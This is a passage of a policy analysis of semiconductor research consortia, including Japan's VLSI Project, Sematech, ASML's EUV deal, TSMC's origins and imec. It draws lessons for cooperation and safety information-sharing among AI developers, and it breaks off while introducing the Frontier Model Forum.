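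The 60 per cent figure comes from *"Hybrid" Organizations* and conflicts with the other accounts. The companies paid about 60 per cent, so someone may have swapped their share with the government's. The same study is probably right that the government's money was a loan, repayable if the companies profited from the results. Kiyonori Sakakibara also describes repayable, interest-free loans. If the companies repaid them, the real subsidy was only the interest they saved and the risk the government carried.

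The project looks small or large depending on the comparison. METI estimated that subsidies came to at most 0.5 per cent of sales, but that figure covers everything these companies sold, and they were large, diversified electrical manufacturers. Sigurdson compares the project's whole budget with chip sales alone and gets 3 to 4 per cent in the early years. According to Kiyonori Sakakibara, the project's average of 17.5 billion yen a year was two or three times what the five companies could have been expected to spend on chip research. This makes it more likely that the project funded research they would not have done otherwise. The sum was less impressive by American standards, since the head of Texas Instruments said that his company could afford as much alone.

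### How much credit the project deserves

Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988, according to METI. Its companies did best in DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, and at one point supplied about 90 per cent of 256-kilobit chips. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) gives a plausible reason to credit the project. Customers chose memory chips on price and reliability, both of which depended on manufacturing. From the 64-kilobit generation onwards, makers needed new and more complicated processes, which the project helped to supply.

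Sigurdson reports that some company insiders disagree. They say the project helped only the equipment makers, and that the chip companies accepted it because nobody refuses money. The researchers had little support from their own companies' business departments. Almost all the work was on memory manufacturing, and it neglected software, microprocessors and other logic chips, which process data instead of storing it.

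The project's biggest technical bet also failed. Its planners expected chip makers to need electron beams in the 1980s, but engineers kept improving optical machines, which remained good enough. Nikon introduced a successful optical machine in 1980 and Canon followed in 1983. Neither firm was a full member, and the project paid them for equipment and services but kept them out of its technical discussions. Even so, about fifty outside companies, including Canon, built experimental machines for the joint laboratory and probably learned from the work. The imported share of Japan's chip-equipment market fell from 70–80 per cent at the start of the project to about half in 1980, which supports the insiders' view of who benefited.

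The dates make it hard to credit the project with the whole Japanese lead. MITI started no further chip-device project for 16 years. Tarui blames this gap on pressure from the United States, in a reminiscence published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Sigurdson places Japan's technical lead between 1984 and 1990, in the middle of the gap. The companies may still have been benefiting from earlier joint research, but they also had strong quality control and could pay for new factories with profits from other businesses.

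The project probably helped five lagging companies catch up sooner. It also gained a lead in electron-beam machines, which the industry did not yet need, but there is little evidence that it made the world's best chips arrive earlier. Similarly, a consortium of lagging AI developers could add capable competitors without advancing the most capable systems.

### What patents show about Japanese consortia

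The VLSI Project is a single case, and it is famous because Japan did well afterwards. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, the economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (1997) tested Japan's government-sponsored consortia as a group. They found that frequent participants spent more on research, and that each extra project a year raised a firm's patents per research dollar by 4 to 8 per cent.

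Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), covered consortia formed between 1980 and 1992 in many industries, so it does not include the VLSI Project. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes that matched each consortium's goals. The economists then counted each member's patents in those classes before, during and after the consortium, and did the same for similar firms that had not joined. They compared the two groups because governments tend to fund promising fields, where patents would rise even without a consortium.

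Consortium members and comparable outsiders both patented more once a consortium began, and the members' increase was much larger. But members were already patenting about 60 per cent more than the outsiders in the year of the launch, when joint research could hardly have produced much. They were probably patenting faster before they joined. When Branstetter and Sakakibara allowed for the fixed differences between firms, the gain shrank to about 5 per cent. That figure is based on American patents, which Japanese firms sought only for their more promising ideas.

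A gain of 5 per cent is real but small. If 5 per cent more patents meant 5 per cent faster progress, a process generation that took three years would arrive less than two months early. Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms do not patent everything they learn, but Mariko Sakakibara's survey, with 398 replies from research managers, is also consistent with a small effect. The managers mentioned training and greater awareness of research more than new products, and did not think the consortia were critical to their competitive position.

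Some consortia did much better than others. The strongest influence was how similar the members' technology was, which the economists measured by comparing their patent portfolios on a scale from 0 to 1. The average consortium scored 0.47. In the strictest version of the test, a score 0.2 higher was associated with roughly a quarter more patents. Firms working on similar problems can more easily use each other's findings.

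Basic research also worked better than applied research. Consortia whose members competed to sell the same products did worse, though this result was weaker and disappeared in some versions of the test. Centralizing the research in one laboratory made no clear difference, nor did the size of the budget. Branstetter and Sakakibara concluded that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but acknowledged that poor spending data might have hidden the budget's effect.

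### Sematech and the two-year cycle

Sematech's managers aimed much higher than a 5 per cent gain. In 1992, under its new chief executive William Spencer, the consortium set out to cut the time between process generations from three years to two. Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) gives the fullest account of what happened next.

The main tool was a technology roadmap, a shared timetable for the whole industry. A new process generation needs new lithography machines, chemicals, inspection tools and other products from different suppliers, all at the same time. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes early and delays everyone else if it finishes late. So chip makers and suppliers met to work out which technologies the next generation would need and when. They also looked for "showstoppers", missing technologies that could delay the whole schedule, and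 put more research into those.

A government advisory committee ran the first workshop, and Sematech then led the work. The first official roadmap, published in 1994, still assumed three years between generations, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and the figure roughly measures the finest features.) In the 1997 edition the companies planned to keep introducing a generation every two years, starting with 180 nanometres. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined their American counterpart in an international roadmap, and new generations kept coming every two years into the 2000s.

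The cycle did shorten at about the time Sematech wanted it to, but it is harder to say whether Sematech was the cause. Competition was increasing around the world, and Flamm thinks faster introduction was a logical response to it. The whole industry used the roadmap, so there is no group of firms without it to compare. Flamm also helped shape the policy of opening Sematech to foreign companies as an official, so he is not a neutral source. The roadmap probably deserves some of the credit, because the suppliers' timing problem was real and no single company could easily have solved it.

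Public money deserves less credit. Federal funding ended in 1996, soon after the first chip generation to arrive early, and the two-year cycle continued without it. The government contributed by helping to set up the organisation that ran the roadmap and by passing the law that protected joint research from antitrust suits.

The chip makers later found they could not slow down again. Companies repeatedly called for a return to a three-year cycle because new factories and research had become so expensive, and successive roadmaps predicted one for later in the decade. Flamm wrote that these calls had gone unanswered. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and it gains no advantage over them if they all slow down together.

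The joint timetable is the most worrying part of the record for AI safety. A similar timetable could help AI developers raise capability faster, and each might then feel unable to pause for testing even if all wanted to. Writing safety tests into the timetable from the start would be easier than adding them later. Competition authorities may also treat a later agreement to slow down as a cartel, even if they accept joint research.

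### How much cheaper chips became

Flamm calculated how fast chip prices fell after adjusting for quality, so a chip twice as good at the same price counts as a price cut. The table shows the average annual change.

| Type of chip | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| DRAM memory | −8% | −53% |
| Other logic chips | −7% | −19% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
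| Diodes and other simple parts | +4% | −9% |

Prices fell faster in every row after 1995, when the two-year cycle began, but the cycle probably does not explain all of the change. Manufacturers generally make diodes and power transistors, the last two rows, on older production lines, so earlier access to the newest process should have had little effect on their prices. Something else, such as weak demand or stronger competition, was probably pushing prices down across the industry.

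Flamm attributed about half of the fall in microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing, and the rest to better designs and other causes, possibly including thinner profit margins. Between a sixth and a third of the manufacturing half came from moving from a three-year cycle to a two-year cycle. The upper figure is a third because a two-year cycle brings three generations in six years and a three-year cycle brings two, so the faster cycle accounts for one generation in three.

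The shorter cycle therefore explains between a twelfth and a sixth of the total fall. Without it, on these figures, microprocessor prices would still have fallen by 55 to 59 per cent a year in the late 1990s, instead of 62 per cent. Flamm thinks this understates the shorter cycle's effect, because the calculation leaves out the extra speed of smaller transistors. The effect also compounds, so after four years at the slower rates, the same performance would have cost between about 40 and 90 per cent more.

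After 2003, limits on power and heat slowed the growth in microprocessor speed. Designers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and cheaper transistors came to account for most of the remaining fall in price. Flamm concludes that coordinated manufacturing research had become more important than in the 1990s.

### Other explanations of the American recovery

American chip makers regained their lead over Japanese companies in the 1990s. Their market share is weak evidence of how fast chips improved, although Sematech's supporters often present the recovery as proof that the consortium worked. Irwin and Klenow also named other causes of the recovery.

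One possible factor is the dollar, which fell steeply against the yen from 1985, making American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. But a weaker dollar should have helped American makers of every kind of chip, and many of them gave up on memory in these years. Any benefit also came slowly, since Japan still had 53 per cent of the world market in 1989, against 37 per cent for the United States.

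Another is trade policy. *第二次半導体国家プロジェクトの発足*, a history of Japan's later chip projects, describes how the United States made Japanese state support a political issue and restricted imports of Japanese chips. This protection should have helped American memory makers most, since Japan dominated memory. But according to Sigurdson, large memory buyers turned to suppliers in Korea and Taiwan. The trade measures may have hurt Japan without doing much to restore American memory production.

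The change in products is the explanation that best fits the facts. Intel and other American companies gave up DRAM and concentrated on logic chips just as demand for personal computers took off. By Flamm's figures, microprocessors made up 29 per cent of American chip shipments in 1995 and 46 per cent in 2004. The Japanese companies were strongest in memory, and when a recession began in the early 1990s they could no longer invest as heavily. American firms recovered more by leading in a different, faster-growing market than by winning back the one they had lost.

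Sematech could still have contributed, because microprocessors also need good factories, and manufacturing accounted for half of the fall in their prices. But the companies would probably have recovered much of their position without it.

### Japan's second attempt

Japan's chip makers were struggling in the 1990s, and its government and companies returned to consortia, founding two large ones in 1996. ASET did research under government contract, while Selete, funded by its members, worked closer to production. Speakers in the National Academies' *Current Japanese Partnerships* put ASET's public funding at almost $370 million over five years and Selete's budget at about $100 million a year.

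ASET's first phase produced 246 patent applications, compared with more than 1,000 from the VLSI Project, which cost about $288 million, unadjusted for inflation. Patents are a crude measure here too, because the government agency that funded ASET kept a share of the rights until 2000, which gave companies less reason to apply. Fujimura calls ASET's results satisfactory, but companies took little interest in them, and the industry kept losing ground.

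Selete's members gave it mixed reviews. In a 1999 evaluation, almost 80 per cent of managers found its timing, efficiency and results acceptable overall, but when engineers graded individual technologies, only 8 per cent accepted the work on writing circuits directly with electron beams. Electron-beam technology had been central to the VLSI Project twenty years earlier, but it was still not ready for writing circuits directly.

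Fujimura argues that the earlier consortium approach no longer suited the technology. In the late 1970s the size of a chip's features depended almost entirely on the lithography machine, so a consortium could improve the machine and hand it over. By the 1990s each step in manufacturing affected the others. To make copper wiring, for example, manufacturers fill tiny trenches with copper and polish away the excess. The surrounding insulator wears down at a different rate, which can leave the wires too high or too low, so the makers of the polishing machine, the insulator and the chip have to work together.

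Japan's consortia kept chip companies, equipment makers and materials makers apart. Only chip companies ran Selete, and in ASET's first phase equipment makers had no direct role in steering the research meant to improve their machines. In 2003 the makers of chip materials, who held about 70 per cent of the world market, set up their own consortium. Selete shared a building with MIRAI, a newer government-backed project meant to find materials for Selete to use. Yet their researchers learned of each other's results mainly at public seminars, and ended up doing much the same research on new insulating materials for transistors.

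Selete's choice of subject was also a problem. It worked on the next generation of chips, which its members would soon be competing to sell, and most of them ran their own programmes on the same technology. Branstetter and Sakakibara's results imply that applied research among direct rivals would bring poor returns. One Selete engineer told Fujimura that the leading companies were already ahead of the consortium and would use its processes only if their own development failed, while second-tier firms would adopt them.

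## Which firms and countries gained

A consortium that makes the whole industry only slightly faster can still change which companies are ahead. The effect depends largely on who may join, what members pay and how long outsiders wait for the results. Sematech's rules favoured large American companies, yet non-members did better than one would expect from those rules. The most lasting advantages from public chip research went to ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan.

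### What it cost to join Sematech

Sematech charged each member 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year.

| Annual chip sales | 1 per cent of sales | Actual fee | Fee as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $0.2 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | $15 million | 1% |
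| $3 billion | $30 million | $15 million | 0.5% |

Flamm and Wang describe the maximum contribution from one member as 15 per cent of the members' combined contribution, which was $100 million until the mid-1990s. Under that rule, the maximum would have risen to about $21 million once members paid the whole $140 million budget, which is consistent with the $20 million that Motorola was paying in 1998.

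The minimum fee was low for the research it bought. A small company paid $1 million to join a $200 million-a-year programme, so by Irwin and Klenow's formula it would break even if each dollar the consortium spent was worth half a cent to it. A company paying the maximum fee needed 7.5 cents.

But a small company could not use most of that research. If it had $20 million in sales and spent a tenth of that on research, the $1 million fee would take half its research budget. It also made fewer chips, so it gained less from any saving per chip. Suppose Sematech's work cut a member's costs by 1 per cent of sales. The company with $20 million in sales would save $200,000, which is $800,000 less than its fee. A company with $3 billion in sales would save $30 million, twice its fee. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million for dues of about $17 million a year, according to a 1992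 report that Irwin and Klenow cite.

Cypress Semiconductor, a Californian maker of specialised chips, was the best-known objector to Sematech. Executives there and at other small firms said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more in Austin. Every member had a vote on Sematech's board, but Irwin and Klenow doubted that small firms would have had much say over the research.

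*SEMATECH 1990*, an official report to Congress (Mayer 1990), described a split among the consortium's members. The largest already had advanced manufacturing processes and wanted Sematech to keep American equipment makers in business, while the smaller ones wanted to get such processes from the consortium. Sematech moved towards the large members' view, and three members later left in protest.

An AI safety consortium with a similar minimum fee would probably lose small developers, whose systems can also cause harm. Its fees should therefore start close to zero, even if large developers cover nearly all the costs.

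### American companies only

Sematech's by-laws limited membership to US-based companies mainly owned and run by Americans, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989). Equipment makers took part through a parallel body, also restricted to American-owned firms. Members could use Sematech's technology overseas only in plants that were at least 51 per cent American-owned. A poster at the headquarters warned that "Loose Lips Sink Chips," and staff encrypted data.

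Sources disagree about which Japanese company Sematech turned away in 1988. Irwin and Klenow name Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang name NEC, which had a factory in the United States. A Tech Monitor report from the time shows that it was NEC. Citing the *New York Times*, it said that NEC wanted to join and that Robert Noyce, Sematech's new chief executive, had replied that the consortium existed to benefit American taxpayers and industry. Hitachi may have applied too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

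NEC had offered to bring some of its own manufacturing technology, a field in which Japan led. Sematech refused, and so gave up knowledge that it was spending $200 million a year to develop. Knowledge could also cross the border through Sematech's members. IBM and Texas Instruments made some of their latest chips in Japan, and at least five members had partnerships with Japanese firms. Mayer conceded in a 1990 report that direct benefits such as jobs and tax revenue could not be confined to the United States, but argued that Americans gained indirectly because a healthy domestic industry made it harder for foreign suppliers to form cartels.

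The nationality rule loosened as the public money ran out. In late 1995 Sematech set up a subsidiary to prepare the industry for larger, 300-millimetre silicon wafers. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, list its 13 founding members: six American, three European and three South Korean companies, and Taiwan's TSMC. Each paid about $2 million for the first 18 months, and no government contributed. Japan's ten largest chip makers belonged to Selete, and together the two bodies included all but two of the world's 25 largest chip makers.

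But subsidies were not the only reason for excluding foreign companies. When Sematech created a broader international body in 1998, again without federal money, it did not invite Japanese companies, according to Semiconductor Digest.

### The one-year hold

Sematech's most criticised rule made manufacturers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment that Sematech had helped to pay for. *DRAM Scam*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes how T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress, discovered this. In 1989 his engineers visited Westech, which made machines for polishing silicon discs, and could not get a clear answer about a machine in a back room. A year later, Rodgers served as an expert witness in a lawsuit over Sematech's local taxes. The court papers included a contract that required Westech to withhold the machine from everyone except Sematech's members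 "for a period of one year from the time of normal introduction."

A year was a long time in this industry. Mayer's 1989 report noted that chip makers considered even a six-month lead in production substantial, and a process generation lasted only about three years. Sematech defended the rule by arguing that members had paid for the technology and should get to use it first. Even after the rule ended in late 1991, members could buy the machines six to nine months before anyone else. At first, members also had exclusive use of Sematech's know-how for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a small royalty. Sematech dropped that rule as well.

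Rodgers also complained that members got machines for free. In one project, Sematech gave Intel a $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. Reason calculated that this $3.4 million equalled 23 per cent of Intel's annual dues, which would reduce its net payment to about $11 million. In return, Intel tested the machine and reported the results. Brink Lindsey, who wrote the article, was a lawyer for foreign clients in trade disputes, so his interpretation calls for some caution, but Sematech acknowledged that the contracts with equipment makers existed.

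### How the outsiders fared

Firms outside Sematech do not seem to have suffered much. By 1989 Sematech could make chips with features 0.8 micrometres wide, but other American companies, including some non-members, had been selling such chips since 1986, so early access to Sematech's technology was worth little.

Lindsey also pointed out that the most profitable American chip companies of the early 1990s included Cypress, Altera and Xilinx, which were not members of Sematech, while the eight largest were all members and six of them lost money. The difference in profits mostly reflects what the companies sold. The newcomers designed specialised chips, for which manufacturing was less important, and several had no factories.

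Share prices give a more direct test. John Horrigan's dissertation on Sematech's technical announcements used an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and attributes any difference from its actual movement to the news. The gains went mainly to members that used chips in their own products, such as IBM, and competition is a likely reason. When several chip makers get the same improvement, they pass much of the saving on to customers, and companies that build computers keep it.

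Some non-members' shares also rose a little. If investors had thought the one-year hold would seriously harm outsiders, those shares should have fallen. The evidence is modest, because good news from Sematech might also have made investors more optimistic about the whole industry, and share prices don't show the effect on small private companies. But it fits with how the results spread, since equipment makers wanted to sell to as many customers as they could and were free to do so after a delay.

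### How ASML came to dominate lithography

American companies once led the world in lithography. In 1981 a Massachusetts firm called GCA sold 175 of the 240 leading machines bought worldwide, and Japan's Nikon sold 15. Four years later Nikon sold 145 and GCA 115. Sematech tried to rescue GCA by buying 15 to 20 of its machines, for $24 million to $32 million, and lending them to members to test. Sematech spent a total of about $75 million on GCA, according to CSIS, but too few chip makers wanted the machines, and GCA closed in 1993.

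When the EUV LLC began work in 1997, no American company was well placed to sell the technology it developed. Intel and its partners needed a supplier to build the extreme ultraviolet machines they wanted to buy. Nikon and Canon led the market, and ASML was a smaller Dutch challenger. Schacht and McLoughlin reported opposition in Washington to letting foreign equipment suppliers use the results. The Cato Institute, which campaigns for smaller government, argued that taxpayers should not pay for commercial technology for firms of any nationality. It noted that the head of AMD, one of the consortium's members, had signed a declaration against corporate subsidies.

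ASML signed an agreement with the consortium in June 1999. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) mentions that the company was also working on an electron-beam method with Applied Materials, so it had not committed itself to extreme ultraviolet light alone.

The government's terms are known mostly from second-hand accounts. *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*, an online discussion, quotes a report from the trade paper EE Times in which Ernest Moniz, then under secretary of energy, announced that ASML would build a research centre and, if the technology proved viable, an American factory similar to its Dutch one. An encyclopaedia article, *ASML Holding*, adds that the company promised to buy 55 per cent of the components for machines sold in the United States from American suppliers. It also says that Congress had to approve any licensing, which is doubtful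 because the Energy Department normally handles such agreements itself.

When ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last major American lithography company, in 2001, officials also required it to make a "good faith effort" to sell its subsidiary Tinsley Laboratories within six months. The government considered Tinsley's skill in polishing lenses important to national security.

These reported terms covered jobs, suppliers and a single sensitive skill, not who could buy the machines or what the buyers could make with them. ASML has only partly kept the promise of a similar American factory, because it now makes important parts of its extreme ultraviolet machines in Connecticut and California but still assembles them in the Netherlands.

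ASML is now the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography*. Nikon worked on its own version but never put it into commercial production. TSMC began mass production with the machines in 2019, about four years before Intel, which had led the consortium.

The consortium gave ASML access to the American laboratories' research and helped it pull ahead of Nikon, but it was only partly responsible for ASML's monopoly. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes decades of collaboration among universities, companies and governments. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung also bought shares in ASML, partly to speed up its work on extreme ultraviolet machines.

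The National Academies' *The Role of Public–Private Partnerships in Supporting Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) advises against limiting such partnerships to American members and recommends letting them share their research internationally. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, by contrast, complained in a statement published by NIST that America had "ceded the frontier of advanced lithography to others." The US government has since taken a stake in xLight, an American company developing a new light source for lithography machines.

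### How a Taiwanese institute led to TSMC

In 1973 Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory that would acquire technology and pass it on to local companies. In 1976 ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. The process was already several years behind the most advanced ones. The engineers came back to run a pilot factory, and in 1980 ITRI turned part of this work into Taiwan's first chip company, UMC.

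TSMC followed in 1987. Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments and then become head of ITRI, proposed a company that would make chips for others and sell none of its own. A government fund put up about 48 per cent of the money. Philips, the Dutch electronics company that had helped found ASML, took 27.5 per cent and supplied technology. Private Taiwanese investors provided the rest, some of them under pressure from ministers. TSMC started in a factory that ITRI had built and hired many of ITRI's engineers.

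ITRI was not a consortium of rivals, and it mostly gave TSMC a trained workforce and a working factory. With these, a new company could start production years earlier than one that had to build everything itself.

TSMC's success allowed more companies to design chips but concentrated manufacturing in fewer. Anyone with a good design could have a chip made without paying for a factory, which let companies like Nvidia enter the industry. In 1992 Andrew Rappaport, an American consultant quoted by Reason, argued that such companies had little reason to control manufacturing as long as enough investors around the world kept paying to improve it. Enough investors did, but fewer and fewer manufacturers could afford the next factory. TSMC had the lowest chip sales of the 13 companies in the 1995 consortium, at $1.4 billion against Intel's $13.6 billion. By 2025 it had about 70 per cent of the world's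 contract chipmaking revenue, according to the research firm TrendForce, and made most of the leading AI chips.

### How far subsidies cross borders

ASML and TSMC are unusual cases, and economists have tried to measure the general pattern. Chip makers learn by doing, wasting fewer chips and cutting their costs as they produce more. A rival can pick up some of this knowledge through shared suppliers, customers and employees. In a 1994 study of memory chips, Irwin and Klenow estimated that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's accumulated experience doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm, and it learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones.

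If an American subsidy led one company to make 3 million extra chips, each of its rivals, whether in Osaka or Idaho, would learn as much as if it had made 1 million more itself. The subsidised firm would still benefit most, but ten rivals together would learn more than three times as much as it did. Limiting consortium membership to domestic firms does little to stop this learning.

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász, Lane and colleagues used recent data on contract manufacturers to estimate learning by doing. Their preliminary estimates suggest that it is weaker than economists had generally thought, but that a substantial share of it crosses borders. They point to licences, foreign investment and customers that work with several manufacturers as channels for this. Companies share knowledge in these ways by choice, and either they or governments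 can end it.

The Chinese government launched the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and followed it with larger funds in 2019 and 2024. Their combined capital is about 690 billion yuan, nearly $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. Unlike a consortium, the funds buy shares in companies, including SMIC, the country's largest contract manufacturer, and the memory maker YMTC. In 2022 Chinese authorities investigated several of the funds' managers for corruption. Goldberg and colleagues found that China's support was not unusually large for the size of its market.

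Since 2019 the Dutch government has not let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. SMIC has still made fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times with older machines. China's public money has therefore bought real progress, but this method is slower and more expensive than using ASML's machines. Chinese engineers have also been trying to build their own extreme ultraviolet machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype was generating the light but had not yet produced working chips.

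### Whether a few suppliers make safety rules easier to impose

Governments could use this concentration to enforce AI safety rules. Nearly every leading AI chip depends on ASML's machines, and most come from TSMC's factories, so a safety condition on these two companies would affect almost every developer of the most capable systems without regulators having to find each one. For example, TSMC could refuse to make AI chips for a customer that would not allow outside testing. The Dutch restriction on China shows that a small country's licensing decision can keep a very large one from buying the best equipment.

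This may not work as well for safety. Withholding a machine is simple, but a safety rule has to influence what people do with chips years later. ASML does not know which chips its customers will make, and TSMC does not see how developers train or test their systems. Neither could check that a developer had met a safety condition without help from someone who could inspect the developer's systems.

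Concentration also gives the supplier and its home government bargaining power. If several lithography companies were equally good, a government could buy from whichever accepted its terms, but ASML has no comparable competitor. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win*, about the Dutch decision to join an American-led supply-chain alliance in 2026, explains that ASML gives the Netherlands unusual influence but also attracts American pressure, because the company relies on American components, software and customers. The 55 per cent commitment may have added to ASML's dependence on the United States, although it was meant to protect American suppliers. An American safety rule would still need Dutch or Taiwanese cooperation, and either government might ask for something in return.

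Enforcing rules through the suppliers also encourages others to replace them. China launched the first of its funds five years before the Dutch restriction, but the restriction gave it a stronger reason to build its own machines. If China succeeds, a safety rule enforced through ASML would bind only developers whose governments already support the rule. Rules that the main countries agreed on would last longer, since fewer of them would have a reason to pay for a substitute.

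The best time to set conditions on a supplier is before it becomes indispensable. In 1999 ASML wanted access to the American laboratories' research badly enough to agree to terms about factories and suppliers. A further duty to report or restrict sales of the machines would have been a small burden then. Hardly anyone could have known that the machines would matter for AI, but officials who fund research into a new chip technology today can assume that AI developers will use it.

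## What rivals shared and what they held back

Sematech spread knowledge mainly by borrowing its members' engineers, as Japan's VLSI Project had done. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan and stayed in Austin for 6 to 30 months, according to Irwin and Klenow. If the average stay was 18 months, about 150 engineers went home each year, or about ten to each company.

Executives from the member companies told GAO that Sematech's technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction." One reason is that engineers learn many steps in chipmaking by trial and error. Ham and colleagues note that these steps are hard to repeat on a different machine or in another factory, so a written description leaves a lot out. An engineer who had spent a year getting a machine to work could bring that missing knowledge back to their own company.

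Sematech's members did not trust each other at first. In the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*, William Spencer, Sematech's former chief executive, recalls an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." He says working together quickly showed the engineers how much they could gain.

Spencer also thought a consortium needed its members' best people, which was a lot to ask. Companies that did not promote or otherwise reward engineers returning from the consortium tended to lose them to competitors.

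### Why the money moved to equipment makers

Sematech's founders planned to run two production lines in Austin, one making a type of memory chip with IBM's process and the other making a different type with AT&T's. A process is a recipe of more than a hundred steps, and a company's version of it largely determines how many of its chips work and what they cost. So at least two members offered their recipes. At the time, IBM made chips mostly for its own computers, so it had less to lose by sharing than a company that sold memory chips.

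Few other members were as willing. Ham and colleagues say Sematech changed course mainly because the chip makers did not want to share processes critical to their success in the market. Gordon Moore, in his account to the National Academies, puts more weight on the members' early disagreements and on their discovery that they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume. Both explanations are probably right, since a company that will not reveal its own process will also see little point in developing a joint one.

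Benzmiller (2011), in *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, dates the change to February 1989. Sematech's purchases of equipment for its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. By 1991, projects with equipment makers took more than half of its $233 million budget, according to Irwin and Klenow.

Machines were easier to discuss because all the members bought them and none sold them. If a machine broke down, the blame fell on the supplier. Many suppliers were small companies with a single product, and Sematech could tell them what the whole industry needed.

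Sematech also developed a shared method for calculating what a machine really cost. Suppose one machine costs $2 million and works half the time, while another costs $3 million and works 90 per cent of the time. If both process 20 silicon wafers an hour when running and last five years, the cheaper machine costs about $4.60 per wafer and the more expensive one about $3.80. A full calculation also counts labour, materials and spoiled wafers. Chip makers could agree on the method, put in their own figures and keep the results private.

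The suppliers also competed with each other and worried that their designs would leak through the consortium, so Sematech moved most equipment projects from its own building to the suppliers' sites and generally let suppliers own the inventions. Its later project on 300-millimetre wafers only tested machines, and the suppliers had to pay for developing them. Borrowed engineers still filled about 90 per cent of that project's technical posts.

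The change suited the members better than the government. Benzmiller concludes that the government received no tangible return of its own from Sematech, partly because it could not focus the research on its priorities. By 1991 Sematech had a list of 58 promised results, which mostly reflected what the members and suppliers wanted. AI safety research could be neglected in the same way if a consortium's members chose the topics and only the government cared about safety.

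### The 1984 Act

Moore said that before Sematech, fear of antitrust law had kept chip companies from sharing much about their work except at certain conferences. American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing. A company that wins a private antitrust suit normally collects three times its losses.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced both risks for joint research. Under the Act's current version, according to PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research Program & Joint Venture Antitrust Rules*, courts must judge a joint venture by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. Partners who notify the government also owe only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose a private suit. The Act does not protect companies that use joint research as a cover for fixing prices or dividing up customers.

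By the end of 1995, companies had registered more than 575 consortia under the Act. Many might have formed anyway, but so many registrations suggest that companies valued the protection. The protection did not make them open with each other. When Sematech began, three years after the Act passed, its engineers still arrived with orders to stay silent.

### How imec keeps rivals' secrets apart

imec, the Belgian research institute, deals with the commercial reasons for secrecy through its contracts. Each company signs an agreement with imec and not with its competitors. It pays to join a research programme and usually sends some of its own researchers to work in imec's laboratories. imec does not sell chips, so no company has to trust a competitor to run the shared equipment.

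The contracts divide the results into tiers. Every partner in a programme may use its general results, which imec usually owns. A partner whose researchers help produce a result may own it jointly with imec. A company can also pay for a private project and keep the findings to itself. For example, it might study a new insulating material alongside its rivals, then adapt the material to its own transistors in private.

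Imec's arrangement avoids the problem that delayed Sematech's production lines, because members do not have to agree on one plan or reveal the same amount. It depends on companies trusting imec, which sees more of each company's work than the other members do. A new institute would need time to earn that trust.

### Which safety information is easy to share

AI developers also have some information they can share with little loss and some that helps them win customers. The table compares several kinds of safety information with their closest equivalents in chipmaking.

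| Safety information | Closest equivalent in chipmaking | What a developer risks by sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| A test for a dangerous ability | A method for measuring a machine's cost | Little, if it can keep its own results private |
| A warning about an attacker | A fault in a supplier's machine | Little, since the blame falls on someone else |
| A report of an accident or flaw in its own system | A high failure rate in its own factory | Lost customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators |
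| A training method that makes a system safer | A manufacturing process | A commercial advantage, if the method also makes the system more useful |
| The abilities of an unreleased system | Plans for the next process generation | Showing rivals what it is about to sell |

Incident reports are the hardest to classify. They are as useful to other AI developers as news of a faulty machine was to Sematech's members, but those members were reporting faults in other companies' products, while an AI developer has to report faults in its own. The risk of losing customers is smaller if the same attack also works on competitors' systems, since customers then have no reason to single out the company that reported it. A neutral body could also remove the company's name before passing a report on.

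### What developers exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about the risks of their most advanced systems.

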